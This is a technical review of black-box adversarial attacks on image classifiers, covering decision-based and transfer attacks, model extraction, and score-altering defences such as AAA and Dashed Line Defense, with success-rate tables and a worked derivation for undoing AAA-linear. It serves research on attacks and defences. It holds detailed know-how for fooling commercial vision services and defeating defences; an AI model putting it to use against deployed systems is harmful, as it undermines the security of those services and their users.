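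| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| TtBA | 0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 59.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

With a limit of 1,000 queries, DPAttack's successful attacks took 131 queries on average, and half of them took 36 or fewer. Javeri and colleagues needed about as many with Square Attack, which uses the scores, under the same limits and on the same architecture. The two tests used different images, and *Random Logit Scaling* found a lower average for Square Attack. Still, hiding the scores of an undefended convolutional network now adds very few queries to an untargeted attack. This kind of attack no longer needs the "tens of thousands"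 of queries that Lee and colleagues mention.

The HopSkipJump row looks too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so more than half of their attacks would have met a budget of 0.05. But Liu and colleagues found a success rate of 21.0% with the same number of queries, and Yuan and colleagues found 19.2% on another network with a budget of 0.03. Different settings may explain the gap, but I would not use these rows to judge how strong HopSkipJump can be.

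A large CLIP model, which matches pictures to text, took more work to attack. DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 98.0% within 15,000. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with a budget of 0.05. They succeeded on every picture they tried against Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% against Baidu and 75% against Tencent, and needed only about 20 queries per success.

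### Targeted attacks in 2026

Targeted attacks remain much harder. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that DPAttack's starting pattern doesn't point towards any particular class. Yuan and colleagues designed GuidedRay for targeted attacks and tested it on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, giving the attacker one picture of the chosen class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 0.03: 1,000 and 5,000 queries | ImageNet, budget 0.2: 1,000 and 5,000 queries |
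|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9%, 8.0% | 1.8%, 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7%, 51.8% | 18.3%, 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8%, 69.5% | 15.6%, 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1%, 38.9% | 0%, 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3%, 81.0% | 24.6%, 40.2% |

RayS fails completely on ImageNet because it never finds a direction that leads to the target class. To measure how rare such directions are, Yuan and colleagues built directions from the original image towards other images, keeping only the sign of the difference at each pixel value. These directions reached the target class 0.5% of the time when the other image came from an unrelated class, and 10.1% of the time when it came from the target class.

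GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the target picture by rotating it, cropping it, adding noise or changing its colours. It tests the direction towards each variant with one query, and once a direction produces the target label, it continues with the block flips of RayS. With one target picture and up to 10,000 queries, it found a usable direction for 42.0% of ImageNet pictures, which rose to 75.1% with ten target pictures.

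The ImageNet results also depend on a large perturbation budget of 0.2, which lets every pixel value change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps. People can easily see a change of that size. Scores still help a great deal in targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues' targeted HopSkipJump attacks on ImageNet had a median perturbation of 0.091 after 20,000 queries, while Ilyas and colleagues, using full scores, reached 0.05 on nearly every picture in 2018, usually with fewer queries.

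### Where label-only attacks struggle

The attacker gets no feedback in regions where the label doesn't change. This is clearest in the search for a first targeted direction, where every failed query returns "wrong class" however close it came. Chen and colleagues suggested that a defender could exploit this by limiting queries near the boundary, or by adding an "unknown" class for images the classifier is unsure about.

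Attacks that estimate gradients cannot work under very low query limits. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump uses 26 queries for its first $\ell_2$ boundary search and 100 for its first gradient estimate, so it cannot take even one step under a limit of 100 queries. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 20 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images, and no rival method exceeded 10%.

Every method needs more queries when the perturbation budget is small, because it is easy to find a misclassified picture but hard to bring it very close to the original. In untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, the best of the six attacks that Yuan and colleagues compared succeeded on only 28.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 56.6% within 5,000.

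Rounding can also make the gradient estimate fail. HopSkipJump's test points are a distance of $\delta = \|x_t - x\|_2/d$ from the boundary point. For a picture at distance 10 from the original, $\delta$ is about 0.00007, spread over 150,528 pixel values. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the test picture would erase the change. The attacker then has to use larger test steps and accept a less accurate estimate. RayS and DPAttack mostly avoid the problem because they change each pixel value by several brightness steps at once.

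Noisy labels do the most damage in binary search, where one wrong label sends the attacker into the wrong half of the interval and later queries search only that half. If each label had a 5% chance of being wrong, ten queries would all be right only 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump became unstable against a classifier that takes a vote over random nearby points, one of several defences that make labels near the boundary unreliable. When they stopped the binary search at a wider interval, the attack worked again, though it converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

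## How transfer attacks use surrogate models

A transfer attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly, as often as they like, without querying the target. Success then depends on whether the target makes the same mistake as the surrogate.

### Why an adversarial example can fool a second model

Classifiers trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns, including some that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, the researchers changed training pictures slightly so that a classifier assigned each one to another class, then labelled each picture with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people. A new classifier trained on these pictures still recognised ordinary test pictures far better than chance,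 so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that go with the new class. Any model that learns those patterns is vulnerable to the same changes.

The gradients of the two models show how much of an attack carries over. Attackers usually raise the loss, a number that grows as the confidence in the correct class falls. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss, and $\theta$ the angle between them. If the attacker moves the picture a distance $\epsilon$ along $g_s$, the target's loss rises by about

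$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta.$$

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) attributes transfer to both the size of the target's gradient, which reflects how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the alignment between the target's and surrogate's gradients. Attacks can transfer even when the alignment is poor. Suppose the angle $\theta$ between the gradients is 84 degrees, so $\cos\theta$ is 0.1, and the target would make an error after a change of 0.5 along its own gradient. If the loss is roughly linear, a change of 5 along the surrogate's gradient has the same effect.

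The formula also explains why transfer can work better in one direction than in the other. Swapping the surrogate and the target leaves the angle unchanged but changes the size of the target's gradient. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) found this asymmetry even between two models of the same architecture.

Demontis and colleagues' third cause is the variance of the surrogate's loss. A complicated surrogate can have a jagged loss, and the attack may reach a peak that the target's loss doesn't have. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) likewise links failed transfers to sharp peaks unique to the surrogate. Simpler models often make better surrogates for this reason. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that, on CIFAR-10, the surrogates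 with the strongest preference for simple patterns produced the most effective attacks.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a task on which they do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

### Making the picture on the surrogate

The basic method, I-FGSM, takes small steps that raise the surrogate's loss $L$ and stays within the perturbation budget:

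$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Wang and colleagues ran an iterative attack on a ResNet-50 surrogate, taking ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255. It fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of pictures but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step of 16/255, fooled the surrogate on only 49.2% but VGG-16 on 54.6%. The iterative attack transferred less well because its ten steps had fitted the pictures to peculiarities of the surrogate.

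Most improvements try to prevent this overfitting. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total $g$ of the gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

The attacker then steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. A pixel value's gradients build up if their sign stays the same from step to step and cancel if it keeps changing. Other methods average the gradient over nearby points, which steers the attack towards broad, flat peaks. MEF, the best of this type in the benchmark, succeeded more than four times as often as MI-FGSM against a vision transformer.

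Input transformations apply the same idea to larger changes. The attacker resizes, shifts, rotates or shuffles parts of the picture, computes the gradient for each version and averages the results. Averaging tends to remove perturbations that work only at one exact position or scale, which probably would not have worked on another network either. DIM resizes and pads the picture, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, and OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations.

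An ensemble attack raises the average loss of several surrogates, so it favours changes that affect all of them. Using four convolutional surrogates instead of one raised the success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% against the vision transformer ViT, and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin, another transformer. Networks of the same family add less variety than the same number of unrelated networks would. The best single-surrogate methods did better than this plain ensemble.

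The table gives Wang and colleagues' untargeted success rates for examples made on a single ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

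The choice of attack method now matters more than the choice of target model. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, I-FGSM rarely fools a ViT, while OPS fools it nine times out of ten. Testing a defence only against I-FGSM or MI-FGSM is therefore not a serious test of transfer robustness. Several later attacks, originally compared with weak baselines, did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older momentum method.

Wang and colleagues also warn that many researchers submit perturbed images with unrounded pixel values. A real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds the values, so tests should round them too.

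### Between architectures, and towards a chosen class

Transfer from a transformer to a convolutional network seems easier than the reverse. PNAPA, which alters how the gradient flows back through a ViT surrogate, fooled ResNet-50 on 47.3% of images. SGM, which does something similar in a ResNet-50 surrogate, fooled ViT on only 18.9%, though the comparison is loose because the attacks differ. LL2S, a stronger attack that also uses a ViT surrogate, fooled ResNet-50 on 76.8% of images, VGG-16 on 90.1% and Swin on 92.7%.

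Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of its original class, so it still works if the surrogate classifies the result as a wolf and the target classifies it as a fox. For a targeted attack to transfer, the direction towards the chosen class has to be similar in both models. Wang and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred much less often than untargeted ones with the same surrogate and perturbation budget, even though the targeted attacks ran for many more steps.

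| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations during the attack, loses the least. OPS, by far the best untargeted method, is mediocre at targeted attacks. Success on the surrogate is also a poor predictor of success on other models. Attacks made with a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks caused Inception-v3, a member of the ensemble, to output the chosen class on 98.9% of pictures, but they never did so on ViT, which was not a member.

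### Where the surrogate comes from

The easiest way to get a surrogate model is to download a public pretrained one. The attacker can collect many and does not need to know which most resembles the target.

Evidence is mixed on whether attackers should prefer a robust surrogate, meaning one trained to resist adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and finds no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transfer. The answer may depend on the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that robust classifiers are sensitive in similar parts of the image, even across architectures, while the sensitive regions of ordinary classifiers have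 almost no overlap with each other or with those of robust ones. Among robust models, a basic iterative attack transferred about as well as OPS. An attacker who suspects that the target is robust should therefore try a robust surrogate, even if it works poorly against other targets.

Public models also serve as surrogates for commercial systems that describe pictures in words. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents an attack that changes a picture until its internal features in an open image encoder match those of a different picture. The paper proves that, after one gradient step, its way of matching local features works better against the unseen model than a simpler one. The proof relies on an assumption about how gradients on the surrogate relate to those on the target, so it explains when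 the method should help but doesn't guarantee that the attack will fool a given commercial system.

An attacker can also train a surrogate on data like the target's. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ensemble of ten surrogates of various architectures, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained with the usual settings correctly classified 95% of ordinary images but almost none of the transferred adversarial images. Square Attack, with 500 queries per image, reduced its accuracy to 26%. Transfer can therefore beat a good score-based attack when the attacker has suitable data, although the defender's training settings change both results considerably. Because CIFAR-10 is public, this is close to the best case for the attacker.

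### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker without suitable data or models can query the target and train a surrogate on its outputs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using only the target's output labels.

They started with a small set $S_0$ of pictures, asked the target to label them, and trained a surrogate on the results. Then they used the surrogate to choose new queries. For each picture $x$ with label $\tilde O(x)$, they computed which way to change each pixel value to raise the surrogate's score $F$ for that label, and took a step of size $\lambda$:

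$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \big\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_k\big\}$$

The attackers labelled the new pictures by querying the target again, retrained the surrogate and repeated the process. The new pictures follow the directions in which the surrogate's output varies most, where extra labels are most informative about the target's decision boundary. When they queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

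The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind had trained automatically and hosted. Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 labelled pictures. A surrogate trained on these classified only 67.00% of real test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. Starting from 150 test pictures instead raised these figures to 81.20% and 84.24%. A good surrogate evidently needs to react to small changes as the target does, rather than be accurate on ordinary pictures.

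Attackers using 800 queries achieved success rates of 96.19% against a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the attackers didn't use them. They made 10,000 adversarial examples from each surrogate, so they needed less than one query for every ten images. Score-based and decision-based attackers have to make new queries for each image.

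These targets were easy, however. Digits are simple, the perturbation budget was 0.3 (six times the 0.05 used in most of the tests described earlier), and the researchers had supplied the hosted classifiers' training data themselves. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google's Cloud Vision, which they attacked in 2018, was instead trained on large amounts of Google's own data.

Attackers can also use a surrogate to get around defences that hide the target's gradient. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradient very small near ordinary pictures. It stopped FGSM when they computed the gradient on the target, but not when they computed it on a surrogate trained on the target's labels. The surrogate had learned roughly the same decision boundary without the flattened gradient.

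### How well labels can copy a model

Copying a model through its answers is called model extraction, and companies also worry about it as theft. Scores make copying easier, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes, but the advantage can be small in practice.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes DFMS-HL, a method that needs no data from the target's task. It copied CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the labels they gave to unrelated or synthetic pictures, and it needed about 500 times fewer queries than the earlier label-only method. Its copies were close in accuracy to those of two methods that use scores, and adding scores to DFMS-HL gained only about 3%. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a test in which the attacker's pictures differed greatly from the medical images used to train the target. Copying from labels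 gave 40.15% accuracy and copying from scores gave 37.06%, compared with the target's 85.72%, so unsuitable pictures were a much bigger handicap than missing scores.

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) copied a robust CIFAR-10 classifier using only the labels it predicted. The copy was 77.86% accurate, 4.71 points below the original, and was a better surrogate for transfer attacks than copies made by earlier methods.

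Cryptographers go further and try to recover the network's actual parameters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, look for bends in the decision boundary. In a network built from on-off units, the boundary bends where a unit switches on or off, and enough bends reveal that unit's weights. They extracted networks trained on small pictures of digits and clothes, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

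The networks had only 16 units in each of four or six hidden layers, and the attackers knew the architecture, so the attack is no immediate threat to a large image classifier. It does show that an attacker can, in principle, recover nearly the whole decision boundary from labels alone. The attacker can't recover the scores this way, because doubling all of a classifier's logits leaves every label unchanged. A transfer attacker doesn't need the scores, though, since an adversarial example only has to cross the boundary.

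### A guarantee with conditions

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a separate surrogate for each image they attack. They use the target to label 300 images, made up of the original and its nearest neighbours in a larger collection, and train a ResNet-18 on the labelled images. They then attack the surrogate with MI-FGSM and submit the resulting adversarial image to the target. If this image fails, they add it to the training set with the target's label, shrink the search region around the original, and start another round.

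The method comes with a proof that it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. Suppose each failure shrinks the radius of the search region by at least a factor $t$, from a starting value of $\epsilon$. Let $\gamma$ limit how fast the surrogate's scores can change, and let $\kappa$ be a lower bound on half the gap between its top two scores on every training picture. The method succeeds by round $n$ if

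$$t^n \le \frac{\kappa}{\epsilon\gamma}.$$

After a failed attempt, the surrogate learns the correct label for the failed picture, with a gap of more than $2\kappa$. Once the region around that picture is small enough, the surrogate's scores can't change enough within it to alter the label. But the proof assumes that the attacker can always find an adversarial example for the surrogate in that region. This is a contradiction, so the supposedly failed attempt must have fooled the target.

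The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. If the target has no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, the method can't create one, and eventually either the surrogate will fail to fit its training images or the attack on it will fail. The guarantee can also take many rounds to apply. With the paper's values of $t = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.125$, and invented values of 10 for $\gamma$ and 0.1 for $\kappa$, it would take 252. The experiments allowed about 500 queries, 300 of which were used for the first training set.

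In those experiments, the label-only version succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images against a ResNet-50, with an average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.153. HopSkipJump averaged 0.361 with about as many queries. A perturbation of 0.153 is three times the usual budget. It also exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, so the scale of these distances is uncertain. On the same architecture, DPAttack usually stayed within 0.05 with as many queries.

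The score-based comparison also looks doubtful. Chistyakova and Pautov report that Square Attack succeeded 26% of the time against a ViT-B with perturbations of 0.25. Javeri and colleagues found that it nearly always succeeded against a ViT-B/16 with perturbations of 0.05, though with up to twice as many queries. The proof is more interesting than the experiments, which don't establish that the method beats the best query attacks.

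### Hybrid attacks

*Contract And Conquer* is a hybrid attack, which uses a surrogate to generate changes to the input and the target's outputs to correct the surrogate's errors. It makes these corrections by training the surrogate. A less compute-intensive approach leaves the surrogate unchanged and uses its gradient as one more direction to test.

Suppose a score-based attacker measures the slope of the target's margin along the surrogate's gradient and along $m - 1$ random directions perpendicular to it. If $a$ is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's true gradient, the combined estimate has an expected squared cosine of

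$$a^2 + (1 - a^2)\,\frac{m-1}{d-1}$$

with the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For $a = 0.1$, 60 directions and 150,528 pixel values, this gives a cosine of about 0.10. Sixty random directions alone give 0.02, and matching the surrogate would take about 1,500 of them. Even a surrogate that is almost perpendicular to the target can therefore save a great many queries.

The measurement also protects the attacker from a bad surrogate. If the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way, the measured slope has the opposite sign and the attacker reverses the direction. If the gradient is useless, the slope is close to zero and the attacker has wasted one direction out of 60. A pure transfer attacker would have followed the bad gradient throughout and discovered the problem only at the final submission.

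A label-only attacker can make the same correction by checking whether a direction brings the decision boundary closer. The surrogate can provide much of the information that labels lack. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests, switching from labels to scores reduced the average perturbation only from 0.153 to 0.122 on ResNet-50 and from 0.165 to 0.144 on ViT-B, with almost the same number of queries.

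## Defences that rewrite scores by a fixed rule

Unlike a hybrid attacker, a purely score-based attacker has only the target's scores to work with. A defender can exploit this by classifying the picture as usual, then changing the scores before returning them while keeping the same top label. Such a defence needs no retraining, and users who read only the label notice no difference.

The three defences described here follow a fixed rule, so the same picture always gets the same altered scores. Other defences, such as the one in *Random Logit Scaling*, distort the scores differently at each query. An attacker can't average away a fixed distortion by repeating a query, but someone who knows the rule may be able to reverse it.

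### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed the oldest of the three, known as AAA. It divides the possible margins into intervals of equal length and reverses the slope inside each one. Let $\ell$ be the true margin, which the defender computes as the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\tau$ be the length of an interval, or period. The midpoint of the interval that contains $\ell$ is

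$$a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{\ell}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac12\right)\tau,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. The linear form, AAA-linear, changes the scores so that the attacker sees the margin

$$\ell_{\text{shown}} = a - \alpha(\ell - a).$$

With the default $\alpha = 1$, the rule reflects the margin about the midpoint of its interval. If the period is 6, margins between 0 and 6 are reflected about 3, so a true margin of 3.1 appears as 2.9. If a random change to the picture lowers the true margin to 2.8, the attacker sees it rise to 3.2 and rejects the change. If another change raises the true margin to 3.4, the attacker sees 2.6 and keeps it.

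An attacker who always accepts a lower displayed margin therefore drifts towards the top of the interval. At a true margin of 5.9, the displayed margin is 0.1, so the attacker seems close to success. Small changes in either direction look worse, because a slightly smaller true margin gives a larger displayed one, and a true margin of 6.1, in the next interval, is displayed as 11.9. The attacker can escape only with a change large enough to flip the label in one step. A longer period makes such a jump rarer, which strengthens the defence but moves the scores further from the truth.

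Crossing between intervals produces a sudden jump in the displayed margin, and this could reveal the defence. Chen and colleagues' second form, AAA-sine, removes the jump by letting the displayed margin swing smoothly around the true one:

$$\ell_{\text{shown}} = \ell - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(\ell - a)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

With a period of 6 and the default $\alpha = 0.7$, the slope is reversed only for true margins between about 1.7 and 4.3. As an attacker lowers the true margin from 6 to 4.3, the displayed margin correctly falls, to about 0.2. Lowering the true margin further makes the displayed margin rise, until it peaks at about 5.8 when the true margin is about 1.7.

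AAA also tries to keep the confidence scores useful. The defender divides the original logits by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, and computes the top class's corrected confidence $p_{\text{target}}$. The defence then searches for logits $z$ that minimise

$$\big|\,\text{margin}(z) - \ell_{\text{shown}}\big| + \beta\,\big|\,\text{confidence}(z) - p_{\text{target}}\big|,$$

with $\beta = 5$ and 100 optimisation steps. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual accuracy, from 3.52% to 2.46%. The search works only on the logits, so it is cheap. In a timing test, it raised the time per picture from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds.

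Chen and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-28, a convolutional network, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack. When not attacked, it was 94.78% accurate without a defence and 94.84% accurate with AAA-linear.

| Attack | Undefended: 100 and 2,500 queries | AAA-linear: 100 and 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 39.38%, 0.09% | 81.36%, 80.59% |
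| SignHunter | 41.14%, 0.04% | 79.41%, 76.71% |
| SimBA | 53.04%, 3.95% | 88.86%, 83.36% |
| NES | 83.42%, 12.24% | 90.62%, 85.95% |
| Bandits | 69.86%, 41.03% | 80.86%, 78.36% |

Square did nearly all its damage to the defended network in the first 100 queries. The next 2,400 lowered accuracy by less than one point. Some pictures are so close to the decision boundary that one of Square's first large patches changes the label, and false scores can't prevent that. On the other pictures, the attack stopped making progress.

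On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, AAA-linear raised a WideResNet-50's accuracy under Square from 9.25% to 62.51%. QueryNet, a hybrid attack that trains surrogate models on the target's outputs, was more effective than Square and cut the defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.63%.

### Reversing direction

If the slope shown to an attacker is wrong, the attacker can search in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues tested their own defence against two versions of the Square attack that do this. One always accepted a higher margin instead of a lower one, and the other searched in both directions. Within 100 queries, these attacks lowered AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31% and 62.91%, respectively. AAA-sine's accuracy stayed above 76% against both, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it resists adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for the defence they face.

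A limit of 100 queries was too low to support that conclusion, because an attacker facing AAA-sine uses queries while getting stuck, noticing it, and escaping, and may have to do this several times.

Fu and colleagues tested a new attack limited to 2,500 queries. The attacker accepts lower margins until 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement, then accepts higher margins until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. On an ImageNet WideResNet-50, this attack cut the accuracy of AAA-linear from 73.4% to 22.2% and that of AAA-sine from 52.4% to 36.8%.

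*Random Logit Scaling* describes nearly the same attack and calls it Pendulum. The paper tests it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 defended by AAA-sine, with up to 10,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, turning after 5 failures | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, turning after 10 failures | 81.42% | 2,946 |

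In a related test, *Random Logit Scaling* found that extra queries barely helped the ordinary Square attack against AAA-sine, raising its success rate only from 44.0% with 1,000 queries to 46.21% with 10,000. Most of the adversarial examples were still there, however, and Pendulum found them.

Pendulum is slow, partly because of the shape of the sine curve. When the attacker is stuck at a true margin of 4.3, the displayed margin rises on both sides, so raising it can move the true margin back towards 6 as easily as down towards 0. But the tactic weakens the attack only a little when there is no defence. Fu and colleagues' reversal tactic left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 5.9% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for ordinary Square, so an attacker who only suspects a defence could use it by default.

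### Dashed Line Defense

Both forms of AAA have long stretches where the displayed margin consistently moves in the right direction or consistently in the wrong one, and reversal exploits this. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD), published in February 2026, to mix the two directions at a very fine scale.

DLD also divides margins into intervals of length $\tau$. Let $b = \lfloor \ell/\tau \rfloor\,\tau$ be the bottom of the interval and $r = \ell - b$ the height of the true margin above it. The attacker sees one of two values:

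$$\ell_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h\,r$$

The displayed margin rises with the true margin on the upper branch and falls on the lower one. The constant $h$, between 0 and 1, sets where the two branches meet, and a fixed set $S$ of narrow strips determines which branch applies. In the experiments, $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$ and the branch changes every 0.12 of true margin, which is the width of each strip. The defence changes only the top class's score.

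The table follows an attacker who starts from a true margin of 7.30 and accepts only lower displayed margins.

| Candidate's true margin | Branch | Displayed margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.30 | upper | 8.71 | starting point |
| 7.20 | lower | 7.44 | accepts a good step |
| 7.10 | lower | 7.47 | rejects a good step |
| 7.40 | lower | 7.38 | accepts a bad step |

Once the attacker reaches the lower branch, every better picture in the same interval, on either branch, looks worse. Reversing direction doesn't help much, because the attacker then gets stuck on the upper branch.

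Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a version that chooses the branch at random, taking the upper one with probability $p$. If no single step changes the margin by $\varepsilon$ or more, and the true margin starts at $\tau$ or higher, an ordinary attack succeeds with a probability of at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \varepsilon)/\varepsilon \rfloor},$$

however many queries it makes. For $\tau = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and steps below 0.5, this is about 0.05%. Real attacks do much better. Square succeeded on 27.7% of pictures against the fixed version on a WideResNet-50, presumably because its patches often change the margin by more than this and because some pictures start below 6.

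The main test used Square with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended networks classified correctly. RegNet-Y is a convolutional network, and MaxViT-T combines convolutions with a transformer. Besides reversal, Fu and colleagues tried accepting worse pictures half the time ("explore") or with a probability that falls over time ("annealing"). The table gives accuracy under attack.

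| Network and tactic | Undefended | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50, standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| WideResNet-50, explore | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| WideResNet-50, annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| WideResNet-50, reverse | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| RegNet-Y, standard | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| RegNet-Y, explore | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
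| RegNet-Y, annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| RegNet-Y, reverse | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| MaxViT-T, standard | 15.1% | 91.9% | 70.5% | 91.0% |
| MaxViT-T, explore | 56.7% | 89.6% | 78.7% | 84.2% |
| MaxViT-T, annealing | 78.0% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| MaxViT-T, reverse | 39.1% | 40.6% | 56.3% | 90.9% |

DLD clearly resists reversal. Its worst result on each network comes from annealing, and Fu and colleagues treat this as its performance against an optimal attacker. But annealing is a weak attack even without a defence. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, close to the 60.9% with DLD. With the chosen settings, the attacker at first accepts a picture whose margin is worse by 6 about 79% of the time, which is close to ignoring the scores. The test therefore shows that a search that makes little use of the scores beats DLD more often than the other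 three tactics do. An attacker who uses the scores better might do much better.

The defence also distorts the confidence scores that honest users see. A picture with a true margin of 5.9 falls on the lower branch, so the defence reports a margin of 0.03. If the other classes have negligible probability, the user sees a confidence of 51% instead of 99.7%. DLD has no calibration term to reduce this distortion.

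### Running the rule backwards

Reversal and annealing change how the attacker reacts to false scores. An attacker who knows the rule can instead try to recover the true scores and then run an ordinary attack. The analysis below uses algebra on the published formulas. None of the papers testing these defences includes such an attack.

AAA-linear is the easiest case. Reflecting a margin about the midpoint keeps it in the same interval, so reflecting it again restores the original:

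$$2a - (2a - \ell) = \ell$$

The attacker sees 2.9 and 3.2, subtracts each from 6, and gets 3.1 and 2.8, so the good step now looks good. This needs no extra queries and recovers the margins exactly, except for those exactly on the edge of an interval. If the defender chooses an $\alpha$ below 1, the attacker also divides the distance from the midpoint by $\alpha$.

The calibration term makes the recovery approximate, because the margin the defence returns may differ somewhat from the formula's. In an attack that Chen and colleagues plotted, the displayed margin was lower than the formula predicts but still mirrored the small movements of the true margin. If the displayed margin is too low by a constant $c$, the recovered margin is too high by $c$. This error cancels when the attacker compares two pictures in the same interval, but near the edge of an interval it can put a picture in the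 wrong interval.

The calibration term might also leak information directly, since it pulls the top class's confidence towards an accurate value, and an attacker could watch this confidence instead of the margin. Chen and colleagues tested something equivalent on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy after 2,500 queries still rose from 71.17% to 82.57% with AAA-linear, so this leak doesn't seem to be enough on its own to defeat the defence.

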